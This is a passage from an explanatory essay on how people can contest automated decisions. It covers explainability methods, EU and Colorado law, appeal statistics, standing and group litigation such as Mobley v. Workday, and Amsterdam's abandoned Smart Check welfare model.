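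Someone who complains that a system ignored her circumstances may accept both the data and the rule it used. For example, she may agree that a missed payment usually suggests carelessness with money but argue that hers does not.

### What standard explanations can prove

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual methods of explaining a decision cannot justify overturning it, even when the person contesting it combines them with sound common sense. This would weaken the claim, common among researchers, that explanations help people contest decisions.

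A person can contest a decision by the decision-maker's own standards in two ways. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it has to rely on a cut-off for their chance of repaying. Its decision is "normatively" contestable if it refuses someone who would have repaid. The decision is "epistemically" contestable if the bank misjudges whether an applicant's chance of repaying, given the facts it has chosen to consider, meets the cut-off. A woman with a true 60 per cent chance of repaying has no epistemic complaint against a bank that requires 90 per cent, even if she would have repaid.

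They examine three methods:

- A counterfactual may show that the bank would have accepted an almost identical applicant. If similar people should get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be the other applicant's acceptance.
- LIME estimates how each input pushes the model's prediction up or down for cases close to hers. It might show that asking for a larger loan improves her chances, which is odd. The model's estimates are then probably wrong somewhere nearby, but perhaps by too little to change any decision.
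- Anchors looks for a few facts that almost always settle the decision in similar cases. It might show that the model refuses nearly everyone who has just changed jobs, however much they earn. If a high income should be enough, the model is wrong about somebody, though not necessarily about her.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each conflict with common sense reveals an error in some case similar to the applicant's. They also give counterexamples in which the decision about the applicant herself is correct. Nearly every model makes some errors, so a bank could admit an error in a similar case and still reasonably stand by its refusal.

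#### Evidence that goes further

They then identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The simplest is incorrect data. If the applicant proves that the missed payment isn't hers, and the bank's model accepts her without it, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its model. To show this, she needs to see her data and have what they call "what-if" access, which lets her enter a few alternative values and see the results.

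The second kind is overruling evidence, meaning facts the model never considered. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, she might produce dated drafts. The paper proves that, on average, ideal predictions based on more information lead to no more wrong decisions than those based on less. Real appeals differ from this ideal because people choose which evidence to submit and officials are not ideal predictors. Officials should therefore ask what an applicant has left out, but still consider the evidence submitted.

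The third kind comes from predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose the bank trains 100 models on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random numbers that start the training. Seventy refuse the applicant and 30 accept her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues think the bank should tell her about this disagreement.

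Such disagreement is a good reason to review her case but a weaker reason to reverse the decision. The 30 per cent applies to a model picked at random, whereas the bank's model has already refused her. If that refusal was correct, the other models' results do not make it wrong. Unanimity would not prove much either, because 100 models trained on the same faulty records can all make the same mistake.

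### What counterfactuals can support

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are slightly more hopeful about counterfactuals. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, where "revoked" includes milder remedies such as a review or a correction. They also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and ask only for the former.

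By that standard, a single counterfactual can be enough to justify demanding a review. A rejected job applicant has a strong reason to demand one if he learns that the employer would have interviewed him had he been white, with everything else the same. Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside and ask what would justify reversing a decision. This difference explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two papers.

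Some people need more than a counterfactual explanation to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs and was turned down after personality tests. Knowing that a better result would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he would still have had to show that his illness caused the poor result and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to help show that it was irrelevant, but another applicant with the same result might not.

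Counterfactuals chosen for recourse are usually useless for challenging a decision, because good recourse concerns things a person can change, such as income, and many forbidden grounds, such as race or age, are outside the person's control. Huang and Grote therefore reject the idea that one well-chosen counterfactual could serve both purposes. They add that an employer with something to hide could choose a counterfactual that is true but not incriminating, such as "you would have got the job with a PhD".

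The work of checking every suspicious counterfactual grows quickly with the number of characteristics. An employer's model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Changing one characteristic at a time would miss this problem. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

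Counterfactuals can also help someone who thinks a generally accurate model is wrong about him, but only if he knows enough to interpret them. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that it would not have done so if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense for most vegans, who tend to get less iron, but this man has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much. He can use the counterfactual to challenge the prediction only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

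Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are a poor tool for dealing with errors in the data, and that the bank should let the applicant check her record instead. For the other grounds, they propose letting her put a limited number of her own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. This would cost more than sending every applicant a one-sentence automatic explanation, but such explanations often give applicants nothing they can use.

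### One decision or the whole system?

In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) use "contestability" much more broadly. They see it as protecting people against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions by ensuring that humans can intervene. They want designers to provide for disagreement throughout a system's life. Their framework includes safeguards built in before launch, channels for requesting human review, tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system, and monitoring after launch.

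Huang and Grote would call much of this justification, meaning the case for using a model on anyone at all. They separate it from explaining individual decisions because the two require different information. Experts can check a model's error rates for the whole population, but an applicant who has been refused needs facts about her own case that a layperson can understand.

The narrow definition is more useful to someone writing a refusal letter, but it can leave the cause of an error in place. The bank whose matching rule put strangers' debts on 5,000 files could handle every appeal perfectly and still keep making the same mistake, and applicants who never appealed would get nothing. Under the broad definition, a successful appeal is evidence about the system, so the bank would have to search for similar cases. The broad definition also allows challenges by people who have no decision to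 appeal.

### Rights in the EU

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to contest certain solely automated decisions, but it does not specify what counts as valid grounds, how a reviewer should proceed or when a company must change its decision. Under the GDPR's general rules, a company normally has a month to respond to a request.

The CJEU further defined the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. She asked the credit agency how it had assessed her, and it refused to tell her, partly citing trade secrets.

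The Court held that she had a genuine right to an explanation. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, quotes the central requirement that the agency explain, in a concise and intelligible form, "the procedure and principles" it had actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

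That suggestion describes a counterfactual, so a bank might try to comply by telling the applicant with 13 points to earn 2,000 more. BEUC reads the ruling as requiring an explanation detailed enough for a person to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. On that reading, an explanation that leaves out the missed payment is inadequate. In any case, the GDPR entitles her to a copy of her data, which she should request along with the explanation.

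#### Article 86 of the AI Act

A refusal that a loan officer makes after meaningfully considering a score falls outside Article 22, and Article 86 of the AI Act may fill that gap. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer if:

1. the deployer made a decision about her on the basis of a system's output;
2. the system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III, other than those used in critical infrastructure;
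3. the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her;
4. she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes priority when both would apply.

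AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out another way for companies to avoid the duty. A system used in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and providers make that assessment themselves. This exemption does not cover credit models, because the Act always treats Annex III systems that profile people as high-risk. The exemption is a greater concern for software that only sorts files before an official reads them.

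Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation but not to a new decision. An applicant who gets an excellent explanation of her refusal may still have to challenge it under another law. BEUC wants official guidelines to connect the explanation to the Act's complaints procedure, so that a person who learns of a possible breach can report it to the market surveillance authority. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they refuse to explain one.

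It is slightly unclear when people can start using this right. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed high-risk duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so a bank could argue that nobody can rely on it before those duties begin in December 2027.

Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive combines an explanation with a right to human review (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025, *The Right to Explanation*). If a platform blocks a driver's account, the driver can request a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks.

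### Colorado's new law

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, employment, housing, insurance and public benefits. It covers decisions that an automated output "materially influences", even if a human makes the final choice, so it applies to many cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

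Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then correct factual errors in her data and request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output.

Several limits weaken these rights. People can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores, so the applicant could remove the false missed payment but could not directly dispute the 13. The deployer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law does not define. A bank might say that reviewing its refusal of a $500 loan would cost more than the loan would earn.

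Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of an extra post. Because the department has so little money to enforce the law, most people will depend on companies choosing to comply.

#### The argument over the rules

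Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The first draft, in the state Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026), would make companies state the specific reasons for a decision and disclose any score or inference behind it. If a landlord doubled a tenant's deposit because software rated her risk of damaging the flat at 82 out of 100, the landlord would have to tell her the score and the data that produced it.

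A person who asked for more information would also get the name of every source of her data, including brokers and the brokers' own sources. This may be the most valuable provision for the applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payment, because she could correct the entry where it originated. A company that could not explain how its system influenced a decision would break the law.

The draft sets a lower standard for reasons, accepting "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of a comment on the department's revised draft of 6 October, graduate student Kerry Thornhill explains why such labels are not enough. An applicant who hears that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she hears that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she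 can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or its conclusion. This is a strong objection, and giving the figures would take the employer almost no effort.

Businesses want more time and narrower duties. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies should get at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The department has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replies that this does not bind future enforcement. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules at the same stage. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date on 20 November for both Colorado's law and California's separate rules on automated decisions.

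### How often people appeal, and how often they win

Banks rarely publish figures on appeals against refused loans, so the best evidence comes from other fields. YouTube's Content ID software compares uploaded videos with a library of copyrighted material and makes a claim when it finds a match. YouTube reported that copyright holders made 722 million claims through Content ID in the first half of 2021, more than 99 per cent of them automatically. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million, or 0.5 per cent, and won 60 per cent of those disputes.

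American health insurers provide figures on decisions with more serious consequences, although the figures mix automated and human decisions. KFF, a health policy research organisation, has analysed the 2023 data.

| Decisions | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube copyright claims, first half of 2021 | 0.5% | 60% |
| Claims under plans sold on HealthCare.gov, 2023 | Under 1% | 44% |
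| Requests to approve treatment under Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% |

For YouTube, a "refusal" in the table means a copyright claim against a video.

About 82 per cent of appeals against refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers, which run private plans for older and disabled people, succeeded, but this does not mean that 82 per cent of all refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win because they send documents the insurer had not seen. Only 11.7 per cent of refusals were appealed, so successful appeals amount to about 9.6 per cent of all refusals (0.117 × 0.817). Nobody tested the refusals that were not appealed, so a low appeal rate does not show that people were content with them or that they were correct.

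The gap between the two kinds of health insurance may depend on who makes the appeal. When an insurer refuses to approve treatment, doctors can appeal on the patient's behalf, and they know which facts matter. A patient who disputes a bill afterwards often has to do it alone. If so, this supports Huang and Grote's proposal for case workers, because expert help may make more difference than a better letter.

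### Gaming and trade secrets

Companies object that people who know how a system works will manipulate it, and sometimes they are right. Colombia used a poverty score to decide who qualified for welfare programmes. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that an implausibly large number of households began to score just below the cut-off at about the time local officials received the formula. The effect was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were buying support.

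Gaming means improving a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. If the applicant earns another 2,000, she is better able to repay, and the bank should welcome this. If a friend sends her 2,000 and she sends it back in cash, only the score has improved. A bank can respond to gaming by checking pay slips or giving less weight to things that are easy to fake.

Huang and Grote add that well-off people are usually better placed to exploit such knowledge, so openness could increase inequality. But secrecy has a similar problem. Colombia's formula was most useful to officials who had it when the public did not, and a former bank employee can sell advice on a secret model.

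The objection is much stronger against publishing a formula than against showing someone her own file. Learning that her record contains a missed payment does not help an applicant fake anything, since she still has to prove that the payment isn't hers. The same is true of a hospital letter. Contesting a decision on two of the four grounds, wrong data and ignored circumstances, requires almost no information about the model.

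Trade secrets raise a similar issue. If the applicant can test her own values, she gets a score of 13 for her real details, 14 with an income of 32,000, and 15 with no missed payment. Anyone who knows that the score is a weighted sum can calculate both weights from these three results, which reveals the bank's formula. A real model would take many more queries to reconstruct, so a limit of ten or twenty per person would protect it fairly well, unless a competitor recruited hundreds of applicants.

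Under the CJEU's sensible compromise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. Colorado gives companies more discretion, letting them withhold trade secrets as long as they tell the person they have done so.

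### Reviewers who defer to the machine

A right to human review gives little protection if the reviewer agrees with whatever the system produced. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

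Reviewers do not always defer to the system, however. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A fault had caused their software to display some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they had not been told about the fault.

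Reviewers may be less likely to accept a wrong score if they read the file before seeing it. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed bad advice from an AI system less often when the design made them think before accepting it, for instance by asking for their own answer first. The participants liked those designs less, and a bank that adopted the method would probably hear complaints from its reviewers.

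An appeals process that never changes a decision can be harmful. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that a "credible second look" helps people accept power as rightful, and cites research showing that they accept unfavourable decisions more readily when given understandable reasons. A company could exploit this by offering polite reviews that always confirm the refusal. Publishing the number of appeals and reversals would make this easier to spot, although a low reversal rate, like an official's high approval rate, proves little by itself.

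Even an independent-minded reviewer can miss the error behind the applicant's 13 points if he only rereads the file. He will find the same income of 30,000 and the same missed payment, and the bank's rule will again produce a score of 13. To find the error, he has to ask the lender that reported the missed payment whose account it was. Thornhill proposes that reviewers record what they actually considered at the time, which would show whether they asked the lender.

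## Who may bring a challenge, and who is consulted beforehand

A refused applicant can appeal because the bank has made a decision about her. The rights in Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act and Colorado's new law cover people in her position. An earlier borrower whose records trained the model has no decision to appeal, and neither does a seasonal worker who never applied because she had heard that the bank turns down people like her. The schoolgirl in the fake picture has nothing to appeal either, because her classmate made a picture of her, not a decision about her.

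These people need another way to bring a challenge. Whether they have one depends on standing, the legal right to bring a complaint or claim.

### Standing

Courts limit standing partly because someone with a personal stake is likely to argue a case properly, and partly because judges don't want to rule on every general grievance. In US federal courts, a plaintiff must show that she suffered a concrete injury, that the defendant's conduct led to it, and that a ruling could remedy it.

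In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a class of 8,185 people sued TransUnion, a credit agency whose software compared consumers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. The software put an alert on the file of anyone whose first and last names matched. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to a business could claim damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332 could not, although they had the same kind of alert on file. On this reasoning, an applicant with a stranger's debt on her record may be unable to sue for damages until the error harms her.

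EU data protection law makes it easier to bring a challenge. Under Article 77 of the GDPR, a person can complain to a data protection authority without proving any damage. But the complaint must concern data about that person, so people cannot use this route if the bank holds no data about them.

| Party | What she can challenge herself | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | The decision, and the use of her data | She may not know that a system was involved |
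| Training-data subject | The use of her data | She has no say in how the model treats others |
| Member of an inferred group | A score attached to her name, or discrimination on a protected ground | Until somebody scores her, she usually has no claim |
| Target of a fake | The maker's conduct, and the supply of a banned app | The maker may be anonymous |
| Person described falsely | The statement, under defamation or data protection law | She may never see it |
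| Bystander | The injury, through a claim for compensation | The claim comes after the accident |
| Recipient of an agent's action | The owner's conduct, if it broke a duty to her | She may be unable to find the owner |

A member of an inferred group is in the weakest position to bring a challenge. A seasonal worker may be right that a model misjudges seasonal workers, but she cannot prove it from her own file, if she has one.

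### Complaints open to anyone

Article 85 of the AI Act does not require complainants to have a personal stake. Any person or organisation "having grounds to consider that there has been an infringement" may complain to the market surveillance authority, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024). A neighbour, journalist, trade union or rival lender could therefore report the bank.

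The complainant must allege a breach of the Act, which is different from showing harm. For most credit and hiring models, there is little to breach until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The ban on "nudifier" apps already applies, so the schoolgirl's parents or her school can complain about the company that supplied the app.

Under Article 85, the authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures, but the article gives the complainant no right to a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data subject can go to court if the authority doesn't deal with her complaint or fails to update her within three months.

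### Organisations that act for others

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit body to complain or go to court on their behalf. The body must have public-interest aims and be active in data protection. The non-profit noyb used this provision to complain on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen after ChatGPT's output falsely described him as a murderer. The person still has to know that something went wrong and find an organisation willing to help.

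Article 80(2) also lets member states allow such bodies to act without authorisation from the people affected. In 2022 the CJEU held that a German consumer association could sue Meta on this basis without naming a person whose rights the company had infringed. This is especially useful for people whose data was used in training, because millions of them may have the same complaint without any of them having noticed. Since each member state decides whether to allow it, whether a body can act on its own initiative over a scraped photograph depends on the country.

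The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, recommends making Article 80(2) mandatory. Its report on workers' data rights in ten EU countries, FES (2025), also identifies a more basic limit in the GDPR, which is built around individuals, whereas labour law gives rights to workers' representatives as such. A union can help a hundred drivers use their separate rights, but it has no general right of its own to see how the company manages the drivers.

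A 2020 directive on representative actions also lets approved organisations seek court orders and compensation for groups of consumers. An amendment in the AI Act added that Act to the list of laws they can enforce. A borrower normally counts as a consumer, but a job applicant generally doesn't and so needs another way to bring a challenge.

### Mobley v. Workday

The largest test of a collective challenge to a hiring system is in California. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his allegation that the company's screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

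Employers had turned Mobley down, but he sued Workday, which provided the software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to it. The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling had dealt with a similar arrangement, in which one firm scored people and another refused them. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday.

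In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin provisionally approved a "collective" for the age discrimination claim in May 2025. People over 40 have to join it individually, and more than 15,000 have. The plaintiffs have also asked for class actions over race, sex, age and disability. A class normally includes everyone who fits its description unless they opt out, and Workday says these classes would include millions of applicants.

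On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to reject the classes and break up the existing collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions", and says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and each chooses which features to turn on. To belong to the collective, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" her. The company argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 there is no evidence that this happened.

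Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. These reports could match even if the feature harmed older applicants. If employers interviewed 5 per cent of older applicants without the feature and 3 per cent with it, the feature would have cut their chances of an interview by two-fifths. But the share not interviewed would rise only from 95 to 97 per cent, so individual accounts would look almost identical. Only selection rates by age would reveal the difference, and according to Workday the data obtained for the case does not include age.

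Workday has a stronger argument when it says that employers used different tools in different ways. Someone who applied only to firms that never turned on the features has no complaint about them. But applicants can't tell which firms those were, and the records that would show this belong to Workday and its customers. It would be fairer to divide the group by feature and employer than to dissolve it.

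If Workday succeeds, the age claim becomes a series of individual suits (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Most would probably never reach a court, because proving bias statistically costs far more than one lost job application is likely to be worth. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

### Drivers who pooled their data

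Ride-hailing drivers found they could gather evidence before suing by combining their personal data. The GDPR entitles each driver to a copy of his data, but one driver's file shows only his own trips and pay, so he can't tell from it whether the company has cut his earnings or he has had a bad month. With hundreds of files, drivers can see how the company treats them in general. Worker Info Exchange, a British organisation that helps drivers request their data, describes the aim as using data access to build "collective worker power".

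In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues analysed data from 258 British Uber drivers, covering about 1.5 million trips. They found that Uber's median share of the fare rose from about 25 to 29 per cent after the company introduced a new pricing system, and that Uber took more than half the fare on some trips. No driver could have found this pattern alone. The averages are uncertain, because drivers who volunteer their data may differ from the rest.

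Workers sometimes have to sue to get information about the automated systems that manage them. Six Uber drivers sued to learn how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings, and drivers for its rival Ola brought a similar case. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*).

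#### What the GDPR amendment would change

The European Commission's proposed amendment to the GDPR would make such cases harder. It would let a company refuse a request, or charge for it, if a person used her right of access for purposes other than data protection. Gathering evidence for an employment dispute would likely count as such a purpose. EDRi (2026) warns that companies could also delay requests on the same grounds. At present the purpose does not matter. In a 2023 case, the CJEU held that a patient who wanted his records in order to sue his dentist did not have to give a reason and was entitled to a free first copy.

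In 2026 the European Trade Union Institute, a research centre linked to Europe's unions, published Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec's study of the proposal. As Turki reports, they reconsidered four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim, including those against Uber and Ola, as if the amendment had been in force. They conclude that workers might have to make more precise requests, or use a lawyer, to get information their employer already has. They also think the proposed changes to Article 22 would make it easier for Uber to defend its automated fraud detection.

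The study starts with four victories, so it can only find ways they might be lost, and the union institute behind it has an interest in the answer. It also predicts how courts would read a text that Parliament and the Council may still change. Still, the Commission carried out no full impact assessment, and the effect on access follows fairly directly from the wording, since drivers who request their files together to compare pay plainly have a purpose besides protecting their privacy.

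Employers see the same wording as a defence against abuse. Germany's employers' confederation supports refusals and fees but complains that the proposal leaves unclear when a request is excessive, and it wants binding criteria in the law itself (BDA, 2026). Clear criteria that targeted real abuse, such as sending the same request every week, would help workers too. A test based on a person's purpose is a bad one, because it would also affect requests made outside the workplace. Privacy International, for example, used access rights to uncover serious abuses by data brokers, for which regulators imposed a heavy fine (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

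### Who must be asked before deployment

All these routes begin after the system is in use. The idea that people affected by a decision deserve a say in it supports consulting them earlier, when the system is easier to change and nobody has yet lost anything.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers, including public bodies and banks that score borrowers, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe:

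1. how the deployer will use the system in its own processes;
2. for how long and how often;
3. which categories of people and groups it is likely to affect;
4. the specific harms they risk;
5. how humans will oversee it;
6. what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The deployer then reports the results to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 generally does not apply to a private company that buys software to screen job applicants, so a European applicant in Mobley's position could not count on an assessment.

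Consulting the people affected is optional, so a bank's lawyers could write a complete assessment of the risks to seasonal workers without speaking to any of them. The GDPR goes slightly further for its own impact assessments, requiring companies to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", but it leaves the company to judge when that is.

Employees can have stronger rights than customers. The AI Act will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that being told shortly before installation gives workers no real influence, and that collective bargaining should cover a system's introduction and design. German law already comes close to this. An employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce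 technology that monitors staff, and if they can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

Bargaining with workers does not have to cancel the technology's benefits. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. The sample is small, and German companies are used to negotiating with their staff, so the result may not carry over to places without that tradition.

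### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair system and to consult people about it. Its Smart Check model ("Slimme Check" in Dutch) was meant to decide which applications for social assistance needed a closer look. According to the official Dutch algorithm register, Overheid.nl, the model was trained on past applications and used 15 data points to label each new one "research-worthy" or not. A member of staff then checked the result. The city left out sensitive characteristics such as nationality and sex, and chose a type of model that shows how much each input adds to the score.

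#### What the benefit recipients said

In autumn 2021, city officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. After hearing the council's comments, they reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. The fullest account is an investigation for *MIT Technology Review*, published in French as *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025).

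The members still opposed the system itself. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. They called it disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The arithmetic supports this objection. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 70 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the honest ones, it flags 21 fraudulent applicants and 97 honest ones. A defender could reply that Smart Check also looked for innocent mistakes, which are more common and can leave people with debts if nobody catches them early.

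The city went ahead anyway, and not all of its advisers knew what it was planning. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner, had informally advised the city for almost two years when he learned in February 2023 that it meant to assess every application with an algorithm. He told Braun and colleagues that he nearly fell off his chair.

#### The bias tests and the pilot

The team found that the model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other groups, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. Other inputs can indirectly indicate nationality, and the past investigations used to train the model may have focused on some groups more than others.

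The city responded by reweighting the training data, so that some records count more than others. In a common version of the method, each record's weight is the number of records with the same group and label that would be expected if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose 400 of 1,000 past files belong to migrants, and officials labelled half of all files suspicious. If group and label were unrelated, 200 of the migrants' files would be labelled suspicious. If 260 are, each of those gets a weight of 200/260, or about 0.77, and each of the other 140 gets 200/140, or about 1.43. The model then learns from weighted data in which migrants' files are labelled suspicious at the same rate as everyone else's.

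Reweighting the data reduced the original bias in tests. The city then ran a pilot on real applications from April to July 2023, and a different bias appeared. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the model first unfairly targeted migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women. Even when weights balance the old files, new applicants may differ from the people in those files. In the pilot, the model was also no better than the city's caseworkers at picking out applications to investigate.

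#### Why the city dropped it

In late 2023, the alderman responsible for welfare decided to end the Smart Check project because it had not improved accuracy and showed a new bias. Two parties on the city council, GroenLinks and D66, asked for a further technical session to examine the model and the evaluation. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the council's members agreed on 17 April 2024 to stop Smart Check and not to develop it further.

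Openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research about the city, concludes that citizen participation played "a crucial role" in the development phase. That is fair if it means the recipients changed the list of inputs. But they had asked the city to stop a year before the pilot, and the city stopped only when its own figures were disappointing, which shows that their consent was never a condition of going ahead. The pilot does not prove that their objection was right, because they opposed the system on principle and would presumably have opposed an accurate one too.

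### Does participation change anything?

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people mainly to make a finished plan look legitimate. They add that machine learning already depends on a great deal of unrecognised participation, such as labelling images or solving the puzzles that websites use to detect bots. People who do this work get no influence over the model they contribute to. Sloane and colleagues want organisations to recognise and pay for participation as work, and to sustain it over time.

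In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues are more hopeful about participation, though they think it cannot replace democratic government and that companies can easily co-opt it. One of their cases is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that collected more than 300 hours of recorded speech to build language tools. It kept control of the recordings and refused to give them to outside companies, so that Māori people would benefit from the results. Unlike the bank's earlier borrowers, these training-data subjects had an organization of their own that could refuse access to their data.

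Such control is unusual. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers on participatory projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They distinguish projects that consult people, include them in some design work, collaborate with them, or let them own the system. Most projects were near the consultative end. Participants commented on things like the interface, but seldom on whether to build the system or what it should be for. Published papers probably overrepresent more serious efforts, so ordinary practice may be worse.

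The best argument for involving the people a system affects is that outsiders are bad at guessing what those effects are. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) argue that audits by machine-learning specialists alone miss problems that depend on how people live with a system. They also point out that some values conflict. For example, explaining a model more fully can expose private data, and specialists have no special authority to decide whether explanation or privacy matters more.

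The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which benefit recipients were more opposed to AI in welfare decisions than other people were. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly, and people who did not claim benefits misjudged how claimants felt. A city that asked only its own staff and the general public would therefore probably overestimate how acceptable its system was, and offering appeals would not make up for it.

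Participation also goes better when people know what they are being asked to decide. IEAI (2025), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich's institute for AI ethics, draws this lesson from a separate exercise on digital rights in Amsterdam, where clear objectives did the most to match people's expectations to the outcome. If a panel can influence only the choice of inputs, the city should tell the members at the start so they can decide whether taking part is worth their time.

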